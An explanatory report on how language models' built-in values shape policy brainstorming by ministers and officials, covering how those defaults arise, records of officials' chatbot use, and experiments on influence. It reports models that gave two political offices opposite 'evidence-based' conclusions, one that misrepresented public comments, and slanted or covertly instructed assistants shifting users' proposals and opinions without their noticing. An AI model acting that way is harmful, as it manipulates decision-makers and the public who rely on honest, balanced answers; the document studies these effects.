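# Aligning Language Models with Diverse Values When Decision-Makers Use Them for Brainstorming

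## How values enter a list of ideas

A language model is a computer system trained to produce text; ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each run on one. Decision-makers (ministers, officials, judges and others whose choices bind people) already use these models to brainstorm before they decide, asking for a way to frame a problem, a list of options or some arguments. The responses reflect judgements about what matters. Alignment is the effort to make AI systems behave as people want, and it becomes much harder to define when people want different things.

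An official preparing to brief a minister on traffic in city centres might ask a chatbot for the best way to reduce congestion. Helming and Marsh give two sample answers to that question in *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers*, a set of guidelines from the research and advocacy organisation AlgorithmWatch. One recommends congestion pricing, a charge for driving at busy hours, as the most efficient solution. The other recommends more public transport because it serves all income levels. Both answers are factually defensible, but they point the minister towards different policies because one is based on efficiency and the other on equality.

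The sample answer in favour of charging also includes the unsourced claim that charging cuts peak traffic by 15–25 per cent. In the fictional scene that accompanies the guidelines, the official sensibly sends that figure to analysts to check, but they cannot check whether efficiency ought to come first.

Local arguments about traffic usually have more than two sides. Here are five positions that a reasonable resident might hold:

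| Position | What matters most | A factual claim it leans on |
|---|---|---|
| Charge drivers at peak hours | Efficiency: less time lost for the city as a whole | Enough drivers will change their route or hour to avoid the charge |
| Expand public transport | Equality: people on low incomes can get around too | Better services will draw people out of cars |
| Leave driving uncharged and add road capacity | Freedom to drive without paying for access | New lanes will not simply fill up again |
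| Protect access for local shops | The livelihood of small traders | Many customers arrive by car |
| Cut traffic for the sake of clean air and climate | Health and the environment | Fewer journeys, and not just smoother ones, bring emissions down |

The claims in the last column may be true in some cities but not others. The positions also overlap as policies, since a city can charge drivers and spend the money on buses. They differ on what the city should protect when it cannot have everything.

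### Framing, listing, ranking

The official asks for the "best" option without specifying best for what. Any answer has to assume a criterion, and it usually does this in the opening sentence, by framing the problem. If congestion is described as hours lost in queues, the obvious remedies are those that get vehicles moving, but if it is described as a cleaner stuck on a slow bus at six in the morning, the obvious remedy is a bus lane. Single phrases can also imply a criterion. In the two sample answers from Helming and Marsh, congestion pricing is described once as the most efficient solution and once, by implication, as a tax on existing behaviour.

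The list of options is harder to inspect, because what matters may be absent from it. The computer scientists Finale Doshi-Velez and Elena Glassman observe in *LLMs In The Public Sector* (2025), an article in the Singaporean public administration journal ETHOS, that a reader can easily disregard a poor idea, whereas an omission can do much more damage. A checker can compare a model's summary with the original documents, but a brainstormed list has no original. Doshi-Velez and Glassman suggest sorting the ideas into groups and looking for what the groups leave out. An official might notice, for instance, that every proposal for traffic safety is expensive or helps only some parts of the city. For the congestion brief, a list with a cordon charge, a charge per kilometre, higher parking fees and a workplace parking levy looks varied, but all four options reflect more or less the same position,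 that driving should cost more.

Ranking brings values in even when everyone agrees on the options and the facts. Suppose, with invented scores out of ten, that charging rates 8 for efficiency and 4 for equality, while public transport rates 5 and 8. Let *w* be the weight on efficiency and 1 − *w* the weight on equality. Then:

- charging scores 8*w* + 4(1 − *w*) = 4 + 4*w*
- public transport scores 5*w* + 8(1 − *w*) = 8 − 3*w*

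The two options score equally at *w* = 4/7, or about 0.57. Someone who puts 70 per cent of the weight on efficiency ranks charging first, by 6.8 to 5.9, while someone who puts 40 per cent there ranks public transport first, by 6.8 to 5.6. A chatbot seldom gives a value of *w* with its ranked list, and the official may not notice that there was one to choose.

### Values, beliefs and opinions

A value is a view of what matters and how much. A factual belief is a view of how things are, such as whether poorer residents drive into the centre at eight in the morning, and evidence can in principle correct it. An opinion is a position on a particular question, such as whether to charge drivers, and people reach it from both their values and their factual beliefs. One resident can support the charge because it saves time, while her neighbour supports it because it reduces pollution. Two people who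 both care most about equality can also disagree about the charge if one believes that the poorest commuters drive and the other believes that they take the bus.

Language models produce answers to questions of every one of these kinds, and researchers need some way to say what an answer reveals. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, separate factual questions (what is the current immigration rate?) from value-laden ones (should we stop immigration?). They put 550 value-laden questions to each model they studied, 50 on each of 11 topics, and sampled five answers per question. A second model, GPT-4o, then estimated how probable it was that each answer supported, opposed or stayed neutral on the topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these classifications by hand and agreed with 92 per cent. The model's "value" on a topic is the average of the probabilities:

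v(topic) = (average support, average neutral, average oppose)

If the topic were congestion charging, a result of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) would mean that the answers mostly favour the charge. Strictly, this measures opinions. It does not distinguish support for charging on efficiency grounds from support on climate grounds. Bhatia and colleagues treat the stance as a visible sign of something they do not observe directly.

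A model reflects values in the modest sense that, over many questions, its answers favour some ways of weighing things over others. A city's budget reflects priorities in the same way. This tendency can be measured without deciding whether the model cares about anything. For brainstorming, the tendency matters most in the model's default answers, which it gives when the user hasn't asked for a particular point of view.

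### Where the defaults come from

In pretraining, developers first train a model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. The model becomes more likely to weigh things in ways that are common in that writing. If the writing included many economists' papers on road pricing and hardly any minutes from traders' associations, the model would probably mention the shops late in the list, or not at all.

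Next the developers show the model examples of requests with good responses and train it to imitate them (supervised fine-tuning). In the experiments of Bhatia and colleagues, this step did the most to set the models' stances. When they trained a small Llama 3 model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with an older OpenAI model, the average probability of a neutral stance on immigration rose by 0.38. When they instead trained it on Alpaca, a machine-written set of tasks and answers, that probability rose by only 0.01, while the probability of a supportive stance rose by 0.15. The makers of both collections wanted to teach models to follow instructions, and the shifts in stance on immigration were a side effect.

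The next stage, preference training, adjusts a model to produce answers that human or AI raters prefer. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which raters compare pairs of answers. The developers use these choices to train a reward model, a separate model that scores any answer by how much raters would probably like it. They then train the language model to earn high scores without moving too far from its starting point. This process brings the raters' own outlook into the model, but project managers and clients often select which values the raters are to favour, as Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*.

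The mathematics of this stage shows what it can and cannot change. In the ideal case, which real training only approximates, the odds between two answers shift like this:

odds after = odds before × exp(β × (reward of first − reward of second))

Here β sets how strongly the reward counts. Suppose a model opens with charging three times as often as with public transport. If raters like both openings equally, the difference in reward is zero, the factor is 1, and the odds stay at three to one however long the model is trained. For the two openings to become equally likely, the term inside exp would have to be about −1.1.

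Preference training often seems to have little effect on a model's stances. Bhatia and colleagues examined two popular sets of preference data and found that the preferred and rejected answers in a pair mostly differed in style, such as length or tone, and seldom in stance. Training on these data changed the models' stances little overall, although with one method the average support on climate change questions rose by 0.27. When the researchers wrote pairs that took opposite stances, some methods of preference training changed the models' stances considerably. These results come from open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the size of the changes may differ in commercial systems, which are far larger.

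Reward models also have leanings of their own, because developers build them from language models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that the same developer trained on the same preference data, one starting from Google's Gemma and the other from Meta's Llama. For a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever in one word, the Gemma version gave its top scores to variants of "Love" and the Llama version to variants of "Freedom". The researchers then tested ten leading reward models on 27 similar positive prompts. Those built on Llama ranked words for individual achievement higher than those built on Gemma did, and ranked words for relationships lower. The pattern reversed on 27 negative prompts, such as one asking for the worst thing ever, as one would expect if the models lean towards different values.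 The researchers found the same split in the underlying language models straight after pretraining. These results show that a reward model contains more than the raters' preferences, but one-word answers are too different from a ranked list of traffic measures to establish that a Llama-based tool would favour motorists.

Developers also write down how they want a model to behave. Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that Anthropic uses one such document, *Claude's Constitution*, in training to create synthetic data and rank responses. The written rules therefore affect the model partly through the stages already described. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by authority, from fixed rules at the top, through OpenAI's system-level instructions, those of developers who build products on the model, and those of users, to guidelines that context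 can override. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI justifies this chain of command by arguing that training a model to obey only what OpenAI thinks is good for society would make the company a judge of morality at large.

That argument applies when somebody gives an instruction. The official with the traffic brief gave none about values, and the company still has to choose a default for such cases. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists the rules of an earlier version of the spec, including a default to assume an objective point of view. Objectivity helps estimate how many drivers a charge would deter, but it does not supply a *w*. Both companies also concede that their models do not always follow the documents, so the actual default can differ from the written one.

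A deployer, such as a ministry's IT department or its contractor, often stands between the company and the official, setting up the tool and adding its own instructions. An instruction to stress value for money would tilt every traffic brief written with the tool. OpenAI notes that users may not be aware of such instructions. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used hidden instructions to give chatbots different value frames while keeping the facts about US defence spending the same. The budget preferences of people who talked to differently framed chatbots diverged.

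Values can also enter through the user's own wording. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?* describes small-scale tests, including one that asked a model to answer two emails about AI regulation and state which position the evidence supports. One email came from the office of a centre-left German politician, the other from that of a centre-right one. The model told the first office that the evidence favoured strong regulation and the second that it favoured caution, with medium confidence both times. The emails also raised different concerns, and the prompt asked the model to be as helpful as possible to each recipient, so the test does not show that changing the politician's name alone would change the answer. Some similar changes of wording had no such effect. Still, both emails asked for an evidence-based answer, and an official who saw only one reply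 would have had no reason to suspect that the other reached a different conclusion.

### Narrow alignment

At each of these stages, somebody's values can become the starting point for everybody who uses the model. Narrow alignment means aligning a model with the values of a small or uniform group, or with one pooled average, when a varied public will use it. The definition includes the pooled average because consulting more people does not by itself solve the problem. Suppose that 40 of every 100 residents put public transport first and the other 60 divide among the remaining four positions. A model that always leads with public transport agrees with the largest group, but the other 60 get a brief that starts from someone else's priorities. This may not be a defect in a tool that a bus company builds for its own planners, but it matters when the same model drafts options for a minister who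 answers to all 100 residents.

Whether this matters in practice depends on what decision-makers ask the models, whether a model's lean carries over into the user's decision, and whether many users end up with the same ideas. If it does matter, someone has to decide what "diverse" should mean, because there are several kinds of pluralism and they call for different answers to the same prompt. The next step is to measure whose values a model reflects now, using opinion surveys and open-ended answers. After that, people's values have to be collected and combined, and models have to be trained to keep several positions, which preference training tends to narrow. Officials with close deadlines have to brainstorm with the models that already exist.

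## Finding out what decision-makers ask the models

A model's default leanings affect a traffic policy only if someone with influence over that policy asks the model an open question. Asking a chatbot what the minister could do about congestion may affect the choice between congestion charges and buses, while having it shorten a finished memo barely changes that choice. We therefore need evidence about what kinds of requests decision-makers make and when, but most published figures count only how many people use AI.

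### Leaders on their own habits

In an August 2025 interview, Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, described something close to brainstorming. He said he used ChatGPT "quite often", if only for a second opinion. Gizmodo's *Prime Minister of Sweden Dragged for Admitting He Uses ChatGPT* quotes his examples of what he asks: "What have others done? And should we think the complete opposite?" The second question has many possible answers. The opposite of a congestion charge could be free driving, free buses or a wider road, and whichever the model lists first has an advantage over the others. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, said "We didn't vote for ChatGPT" and warned of overconfidence in the system.

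Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, has described using chatbots more heavily. He told Die Zeit, in an interview quoted by AlgorithmWatch, that he often spends one or two hours a day with them, particularly Claude, to structure his thoughts. He gives the model unordered ideas, asks it to structure them and add two or three more, thinks about the result and goes back, usually for four or five rounds. The chancellor, Friedrich Merz, has also said that he tried an AI tool on his government's "active pension" bill. He found the results astonishing, even down to specific wording, but gave no details of the tool.

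These are self-reports by politicians, who may want to look modern, a possibility Gizmodo raises about Kristersson. None of the three accounts includes a conversation with the model, so an outsider cannot tell which ideas came from it or whether any of them became policy.

In South Korea the model's answer did become public. President Lee Jae Myung wanted the heads of two new agencies, one for investigating serious crimes and one for prosecution, to attend cabinet meetings. Critics objected that these agencies might have to investigate the government. On 21 October 2026 Lee posted a rebuttal on X headed "I asked Gemini", referring to Google's chatbot, and cited the law that places both agencies under the president's authority. The Korea Times' *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics* (2026) reports that opposition politicians then put their own questions to Gemini and published answers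 that favoured their side. One lawmaker reported an answer calling regular attendance inappropriate. Another, Na Kyung-won, accused Lee of obtaining "a biased answer through a biased question".

Lee's office replied that he had only checked facts about the law and had not asked AI how to govern. This seems right about part of the post. Whether the law puts the agencies under the president is a factual question, but whether their heads should sit in cabinet depends on how one weighs presidential supervision against the appearance of independence. UDN's *李在明稱「我問過Gemini」作施政答辯* (2026) reproduces the Korean text of the post, which also calls the critics' position sophistry and a dangerous idea, judgments that no statute could establish. The conflicting answers may have come from different questions, slanted wording or ordinary variation between runs, and nobody can tell which without the full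 prompts.

The episode is weak evidence of brainstorming, though. Lee had been calling for the agency heads to attend since January, and he said he cited Gemini to show that his critics had basic facts wrong, not because he lacked the answer. An earlier remark may be better evidence of his thinking. Before taking office, Lee said he relied on ChatGPT more than on his aides for data research and analysis, according to The Business Times' *AI won’t replace the president. It might govern our decisions*.

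### What "official use" leaves out

The public can check such remarks by requesting government records under freedom-of-information laws. The magazine New Scientist used the British law to obtain the ChatGPT prompts of Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published the seven prompts in *Plain text copy of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025). Kyle asked, among other things, which podcasts he should appear on, what digital inclusion means and why small and medium-sized British businesses were so slow to adopt AI.

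The question about businesses comes closest to brainstorming. Carrigan notes in *How do government ministers use ChatGPT?* that ChatGPT returned a ten-point list of obstacles. Such a list is easy to turn into a list of remedies, and calling the items obstacles presupposes that the businesses ought to adopt AI faster. The release does not show what Kyle did with the list.

Seven prompts are also a poor guide to how often he used the tool, because the request covered only prompts he wrote as secretary of state. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology refused a request for the full export because Kyle's account mixed official and private prompts, and separating them would have exceeded the £600 cost limit. AlgorithmWatch reports that the government rejected further requests for broader lists of prompts as "vexatious".

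The same distinction matters in the German case. When AlgorithmWatch asked for Wildberger's official prompts, his ministry answered that he had not used AI chatbots in his function as minister. That could be consistent with his interview if the ministry counts using them to structure his thoughts as private. But a minister's thoughts about digital policy are hard to separate from his job, and a definition of official use that omits them leaves out the use most likely to shape a decision. The research ministry gave a similar answer about its minister, Dorothee Bär.

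Some denials are probably true. According to a freedom-of-information reply described by Tech.eu, Kyle's successor, Liz Kendall, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had not used chatbots for ministerial business since their appointments in September 2025. Both use AI privately. But a government spokesperson said that AI tools support the work the two ministers direct. A minister who doesn't use chatbots can still receive a brief with options that came from one.

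Ireland's rules go further. In parliamentary answers collected by The Irish Times, the finance department said staff should not use AI to generate ministerial speeches or memos for government, and the agriculture department said it does not permit AI for drawing up policy documents. The health department does not allow generative AI in official work without an approved business case. The enterprise department is more open. It lists research, first drafts and "supporting decision making" among general uses, provided staff make their own value judgements.

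A ban on AI-generated documents doesn't necessarily stop decision-makers from brainstorming with a chatbot. An official can ask one for six ways to cut congestion and then write the whole memo herself. The memo would comply with the ban even if its options came from the model.

### Reading the logs

The most direct evidence of what officials type into language models comes from Washington state. Sanford (2025), in *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work*, reports on thousands of pages of chat logs that two public broadcasters obtained through records requests to nearly a dozen cities. He found mostly mundane uses, such as debugging code, formatting spreadsheets and softening the tone of emails.

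Policy questions appear among the routine ones. A staff member in Everett uploaded a draft ordinance on tenant protection and asked which policy questions the city should consider. The answer would frame the issue, and it could begin with evictions or with landlords' costs. An employee in Bellingham was struggling to persuade the city to fund climate action and asked what to do about it. Another user gave ChatGPT the campaign website of a boss's political opponent and asked for arguments against voting for that candidate.

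Staff also used the model to find out what residents wanted. One employee asked ChatGPT for the main themes in public comments on Everett's development plan. It grouped 29 comments together and described them as showing significant concern about rapid growth. The employee reread them and found that they mostly supported more housing and higher density. If she had not checked, the city would have started drawing up options with the opposite view of these residents' priorities.

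Sanford obtained no logs from elected officials. Bellingham's mayor, Kim Lund, told him that she had used ChatGPT and Claude in her role but had not logged in, so her chats were not saved. She considered the work "transitory" and said that she now logs in. Labels could not replace the missing logs, because none of the records Sanford reviewed disclosed the use of AI, although state guidance calls for disclosure. The logs he did obtain prove that city staff brainstorm with chatbots, but they don't show how often.

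### The tariff formula

Without logs, people look for signs of a chatbot's influence in the policy itself. When the Trump administration announced its tariffs in April 2025, observers worked out a formula that would produce the published numbers. Several chatbots gave much the same formula when asked how to "solve" trade deficits, and many people concluded that the administration had got it from a chatbot.

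AlgorithmWatch, which recounts the episode, concedes that the claim cannot be proved. The match shows that a chatbot could have supplied the formula, but it would be strong evidence that one did only if officials were unlikely to devise the same formula on their own. The chatbots' own answers described the formula as extremely simplistic, and a person in a hurry might well come up with it. Officials and chatbots may also have drawn on the same earlier writing about trade. A dated prompt from before the announcement would largely settle the matter. Until one appears, the tariffs should not count as a case of a model shaping policy.

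### What the surveys count

Surveys can reach people who would never appear in a newspaper, including those who use AI without telling anyone. The best-known recent one is the *Public Sector AI Adoption Index 2026* (2026), which the British research company Public First produced for the Center for Data Innovation with sponsorship from Google. Apolitical (2026), a training and networking platform for public servants, reports a similar headline figure; Google.org supports its programme on AI in government. *AI Adoption Rapidly Growing in Public Sector*, an article by Makridis, presents results for the United States from the polling company Gallup. The British government included two questions on AI in its annual staff survey, as Dunton (2026) reports in *People Survey 2025*. *The adoption of Generative AI in EU public administrations*, a study by Mikalef, Medaglia and colleagues (2026) for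 the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, gives an older figure for European managers.

| Source | Who answered | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First | 3,335 public servants in ten countries, late 2025 | Using AI | 74% |
| Apolitical | Nearly 5,000 public servants who took its AI readiness check in 2025 | Using generative AI tools | 76% |
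| Makridis | US public-sector employees, last quarter of 2025 | Using AI at least a few times a year | 43% |
| Dunton | 343,961 UK civil servants, autumn 2025 | Saving at least an hour a week by using AI for work | 27% |
| Mikalef and colleagues | Public managers in the EU, early 2024 | Using ChatGPT or similar tools in their work | 30% |

Differences between the surveys help explain the spread from 27 to 76 per cent. People who choose to take a test of their readiness for AI are more likely than their colleagues to use it. Gallup counts someone who asks a chatbot for ideas once a month as a user, but that person probably doesn't save an hour a week. The European figure is out of date, and another 44 per cent of those managers already planned to start.

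The samples include few senior people. Public First recruited its respondents from online panels whose members opt in for a small payment, and its *Methodology* puts the share of senior leaders or executives at 11 per cent. That is about 367 people across ten countries, or about 37 per country. Even in a true random sample, a percentage based on 37 people could easily be off by 16 points in either direction.

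None of the five figures measures brainstorming. The two questions in the British staff survey were about time saved and whether AI would change people's jobs. Public First's *Public Sector AI Adoption*, a factsheet on the 345 British respondents, describes use as largely confined to basic tasks such as drafting and analysis. It reports that 26 per cent use AI to improve workflows and 17 per cent use it for advanced or technical tasks. "Analysis" could mean listing policy options or just adding up figures.

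Surveys of the general workforce include better questions. In the second quarter of 2025, Gallup asked American employees who used AI at work at least once a year what they used it for, and 41 per cent said they used it to generate ideas, according to a blog summary, *How U.S. Employees Report Using AI at Work* (2025). The research institute GKI surveyed 1,000 people in Hungary that July, and 36 per cent named brainstorming and other creative tasks as a workplace use, second only to information search, according to D&T's *AI at Work* (2025).

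A rough estimate for American public employees would multiply the two Gallup figures:

0.43 × 0.41 ≈ 0.18

Perhaps one in six public employees uses AI to generate ideas at work at least occasionally. This estimate assumes that public employees who use AI resemble other employees who do, and it combines results from different quarters. It also counts ideas for any purpose, not only policy.

Interviews give a better sense of what decision-makers use the ideas for. Mikalef and colleagues drew on 31 interviews held between March and November 2025 in eight administrations, including the city of Copenhagen, a German federal ministry and the European Commission's digital department. Interviewees said they used AI to generate alternatives, test ideas, structure their thinking and draft briefs. The researchers chose people with experience of the technology, so the interviews establish that the practice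 exists in these places but not how common it is. ANZSOG's *How public servants use Generative AI in their work* (2026) summarises 37 interviews with Australian public servants from the winter of 2024–25. Some of them had AI write first drafts of policy briefs, and a first draft usually determines which options a brief discusses.

Much of this use happens outside official systems. Researchers call it shadow use when employees adopt a tool without formal approval. One data scientist told Mikalef and colleagues that such use of commercial tools was probably "very significant", and interviewees often found the approved tools less capable. Boucher, Tangi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in *GenAI in the shadows*, a survey of public managers in seven EU countries, where those who used generative AI often wanted help with writing. Public First found that among enthusiastic users in organisations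 that provide poor access to AI, 64 per cent use personal logins and 70 per cent use AI for work without their manager knowing. These percentages do not apply to public servants in general, but they suggest that when a department offers no tool, a lack of recorded use is weak evidence that its staff are not using AI.

Evidence on decision-makers outside government is even thinner. The Hoover Institution surveyed more than a thousand civil servants in twelve American states and put the judiciary among the groups with the lowest use, from 13 per cent down to zero. That survey dates from 2024 or earlier and covers court employees as a group, so it does not show what judges do now. It found the highest adoption among senior staff, which is a reason not to assume that only people below the decision-makers brainstorm with models. The closest evidence on company executives is the Gallup figure on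 idea generation, which does not separate them from their employees. Developers have access to the conversations, but even a perfect count of requests for policy ideas would not show them which users have the authority to make decisions that bind others.

### An inventory for one decision

An organisation can learn more about its own use of chatbots than it can from any of these sources. The simplest way is to take a recent decision and ask everyone who worked on it whether they asked a chatbot for a framing, options or arguments before the recommendation was settled. A broader question, such as "Do you use AI?", would also count people who only used it to correct punctuation. Staff also need an assurance that they won't get into trouble for admitting they used a personal account.

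For the congestion brief, the answers might look like this (the entries are invented):

| Who asks | At what stage | With which model | Who sees the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy officer | Framing the problem | The ministry's assistant, with the IT department's instructions | Only the officer |
| Team leader | Listing options | The same assistant | The team, in shared notes |
| Economist | Checking a forecast after the team has fixed the options | A commercial chatbot on a work account | The team, with the calculations |
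| Minister's adviser | Second opinion the night before the decision | A chatbot on a personal phone | The adviser, who tells the minister |

The economist's use probably matters least for values, because the options are already under consideration. The adviser's use may matter most, and it is also the one a records request is most likely to miss. The policy officer's use is also easy to overlook, because by the time the brief reaches the minister, the framing looks like the department's own.

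The entry for the model needs a date and, where possible, a version. According to AlgorithmWatch, Redbox, the British government's in-house chatbot, had over 6,000 users and 30,000 messages a week in summer 2025, and the government was winding it down by October. Officials who moved to Microsoft's Copilot or Google's Gemini may have got different defaults from the same prompts. Keeping the prompt with the answer also helps, and would have cleared up much of the Korean argument. If the team leader and the adviser both propose a cordon charge, the minister can check whether they reached it separately or took it from the same model.

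## Testing whether a model's values reach the user's decision

Even if the team leader's notes show that the cordon charge came from a chatbot, the team might have arrived at the same idea without help, as with the tariff formula. To be certain that the chatbot made a difference, the minister would need to know what the team leader would have proposed after talking to a different model or to none. Nobody can observe that for one person, but an experiment can estimate it for groups.

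For the congestion brief, researchers might recruit a few hundred officials and ask for their views on driving charges several weeks in advance. They would then assign each official at random to an assistant that leans towards efficiency, an assistant that leans towards equality, or no assistant. Every official would divide 100 budget points among five traffic policies and then answer the opening questions again. Because chance decides who gets which assistant, the groups should be alike on average in everything else. The effect of an assistant is then:

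effect = average change with the assistant − average change in the comparison group

If officials with the efficiency assistant raise charging from 20 points to 29, and officials without an assistant raise it from 20 to 23, the assistant's effect is 6 points. The other 3 points come from something both groups did, such as thinking about traffic for half an hour. The 6 points include any effect of using an assistant at all, as well as the effect of this assistant's slant. Comparing its users with officials who use a neutral assistant isolates the effect of the slant.

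Researchers need both the budget and the survey because a model's values can affect a decision in three ways. An official may adopt a suggestion in the brief without changing her mind. She may change her attitude, so that she gives efficiency more weight next time. Or she may never think of an option because the model left it out and the list looked complete. Researchers can detect adoption in the text she hands in and a change of attitude in a later survey. An omission is harder to detect because they have to compare her options with those of people who didn't start from the same list.

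### Adopting a suggestion

*Exploring the Impact of AI Value Alignment in Collaborative Ideation* (Guo, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2024) reports the published experiment that most resembles a policy brainstorm. In it, 180 Americans proposed practical solutions to problems involving economics, automation or the structure of organisations. Each wrote one proposal alone and another after chatting with an assistant built on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. A short instruction gave the assistant its values. On automation, for example, one version was told to support replacing labour for efficiency, another to value keeping people in meaningful work, and a neutral version to recognise the benefits of both.

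GPT-4 then scored which side each proposal favoured, from 0 to 10. Three human raters scored a sample of the economics proposals, and their scores correlated closely with GPT-4's (0.84).

| Assistant | Average score of the final proposal |
|---|---|
| Leaning towards the high end of the scale | 7.49 |
| Neutral | 5.51 |
| Leaning towards the low end | 3.65 |
| None | 5.91 |

The 3.84-point gap between the two slanted assistants is large, about 1.2 times the typical spread of scores within a group. Compared with proposals people wrote alone, those written with one slanted assistant were 1.6 points further in one direction, and those written with the other were 2.3 points further in the opposite direction. Participants whose assistant shared their values tended to write more one-sided proposals, while those whose assistant had opposing values tended to write proposals closer to the middle.

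The assistant's values did not significantly affect how participants rated their ideas. People who used an assistant felt less ownership of what they wrote, averaging between 2.59 and 2.98 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.87 for people who worked alone. But how influenced participants felt did not correlate with how far their proposals had actually moved. An official could therefore know that a chatbot had helped with her brief without knowing that it had shifted what she proposed.

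The two slanted assistants made no clear difference in the economics problems, which are the closest to a dispute between efficiency and equality. Guo and colleagues suggest this is because most participants already leaned strongly towards equality, but with 60 people in each subject area, the experiment was also too small to settle the matter. They also report identical averages and an identical test statistic for idea quality and for opinions of the assistant. These figures include an average for people who had no assistant, so they probably belong to idea quality, and the result about opinions of the assistant is best ignored.

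In an earlier and much larger experiment, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) tested a writing assistant instead of a chat. For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, they asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others saw suggested continuations from GPT-3, which the researchers set up to argue for one side. People whose assistant favoured social media were twice as likely as people writing alone to argue that it is good for society, and the critical assistant had an equally strong effect in the other direction.

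On average, participants wrote 63 per cent of their sentences entirely themselves and accepted only 11.5 per cent whole from the assistant. In the rest, the participant usually started the sentence and the assistant's suggestion finished it. The slant appeared from the first sentence onwards, which Jakesch and colleagues take as a sign that participants were not just gradually persuaded by good arguments.

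### Changing an attitude

People can write a sentence in a post without believing it, so Jakesch and colleagues also asked participants afterwards what they thought. Of those who wrote alone, 35 per cent said that social media is good for society, compared with 45 per cent of those who had the favourable assistant. The effect sizes were 0.22 standard deviations for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one. If opinions follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.22 means that a randomly chosen person who had the favourable assistant would hold a more favourable view than a randomly chosen person who wrote alone about 56 times in 100, instead of 50. That is a small change for one person after a task of about six minutes.

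This experiment did not reliably measure what each participant thought beforehand, because the researchers asked only at the end, when the assistant had already slightly altered participants' memory of their earlier opinion. A follow-up by Sterling Williams-Ceci and several of the same researchers, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, provided that measure. Dolan (2026) describes the follow-up's two experiments in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

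In one experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools, some of them with suggestions from GPT-3.5 that favoured it. The people who received suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's side, on a five-point scale, than those who wrote alone. The shift also appeared among the roughly 30 per cent who accepted none of the suggested words. Another group read the model's arguments as a fixed list before writing, which had a weaker effect than the interactive suggestions. A brainstormed list of traffic measures is more like that fixed list, so the half-point may overstate the effect on an official who asks once and reads the answer. Wildberger's four or five rounds a session are closer to the interactive suggestions.

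The other experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people with criminal convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4 made the suggestions this time. Participants who received suggestions moved from their earlier position towards the assistant's, while those who wrote alone did not. About three-quarters of the people who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

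Unlike these two projects, *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) had participants make decisions. The researchers recruited 299 Americans, about half Democrats and half Republicans, and assigned each to a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5. In one task, participants played the mayor of a city and divided leftover funds among four areas. They sent their first split to the model for feedback, discussed it and then submitted a final one.

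The largest changes came from people whose model opposed their party. In percentage points of the budget, they were:

| Area | Democrats with the conservative model | Republicans with the liberal model |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans | +5.5 | −1.8 |

These are changes from each person's first split. Compared with the neutral model, Democrats' shifts in education and veterans' services are statistically clear, as are Republicans' shifts in education and public safety. The other four shifts are weaker or indistinguishable from those in the neutral group. On a $100 million budget, a typical Democrat using the conservative model would have taken almost $6 million from education.

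The budget task does not separate changed attitudes from copied numbers. Nearly half of the participants (48 per cent) asked the model for its opinion on how to split the money, and someone could use its numbers without coming to care more about veterans. The other task gives better evidence of changed attitudes. Participants asked the model about two obscure political topics, such as covenant marriage, and rated their opinion before and after. On topics that conservatives usually favour, the odds of a larger move in the conservative direction were about 2.7 times as high for Democrats who used the conservative model as for those who used the neutral one (e^0.98, from the published coefficient).

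On topics that liberals usually favour, such as multifamily housing, the liberal model had no more effect than the neutral one, which had already moved members of both parties in the liberal direction. Fisher and colleagues had no group that worked without a model, so this shift may reflect a slant in the neutral model or simply participants learning what multifamily housing is. In the brainstorming experiment by Guo and colleagues, the neutral assistant made no detectable difference compared with working alone.

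Fisher and colleagues also had a newer model, GPT-4, label each budget conversation to see how the slanted versions influenced people. The three versions did not differ clearly in persuasion techniques, such as appeals to authority or repetition, but they differed considerably in framing. The conservative version's answers were more often about the safety of citizens and the sacrifices of veterans, while the liberal version's were more often about a fairer society and vulnerable residents. Two briefs on congestion would differ in the same way if one described hours lost in queues and the other described a cleaner's slow bus.

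Fisher and colleagues' conclusion that people moved even further when the model shared their politics is doubtful. The table above suggests the opposite, and Republicans with the conservative model did not move significantly more on conservative topics than Republicans with the neutral one, probably because they already agreed. The paper's main result is better supported and is consistent with the defence-spending experiment by Wise and colleagues.

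Experiments on deliberate persuasion give a poor estimate of what happens in a brainstorm, because a chatbot that an official asks for six ways to cut traffic hasn't been told to persuade her. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), researchers instructed models to convince people to support or oppose a public policy, then checked whether participants would sign a petition or give up part of their bonus for a (fictitious) civic organisation. The distinction isn't perfectly sharp, since Guo and colleagues also told their assistants which side to support. The petition and donation would still be worth borrowing for brainstorming studies, because they take more commitment than ticking a box in a survey.

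### Options the model left out

None of these experiments isolates the effect of omitting an idea. When a participant in Guo and colleagues' study proposed automating a task, the researchers could not tell from the score of her final proposal whether she had considered keeping the workers and rejected the idea, or had never thought of it.

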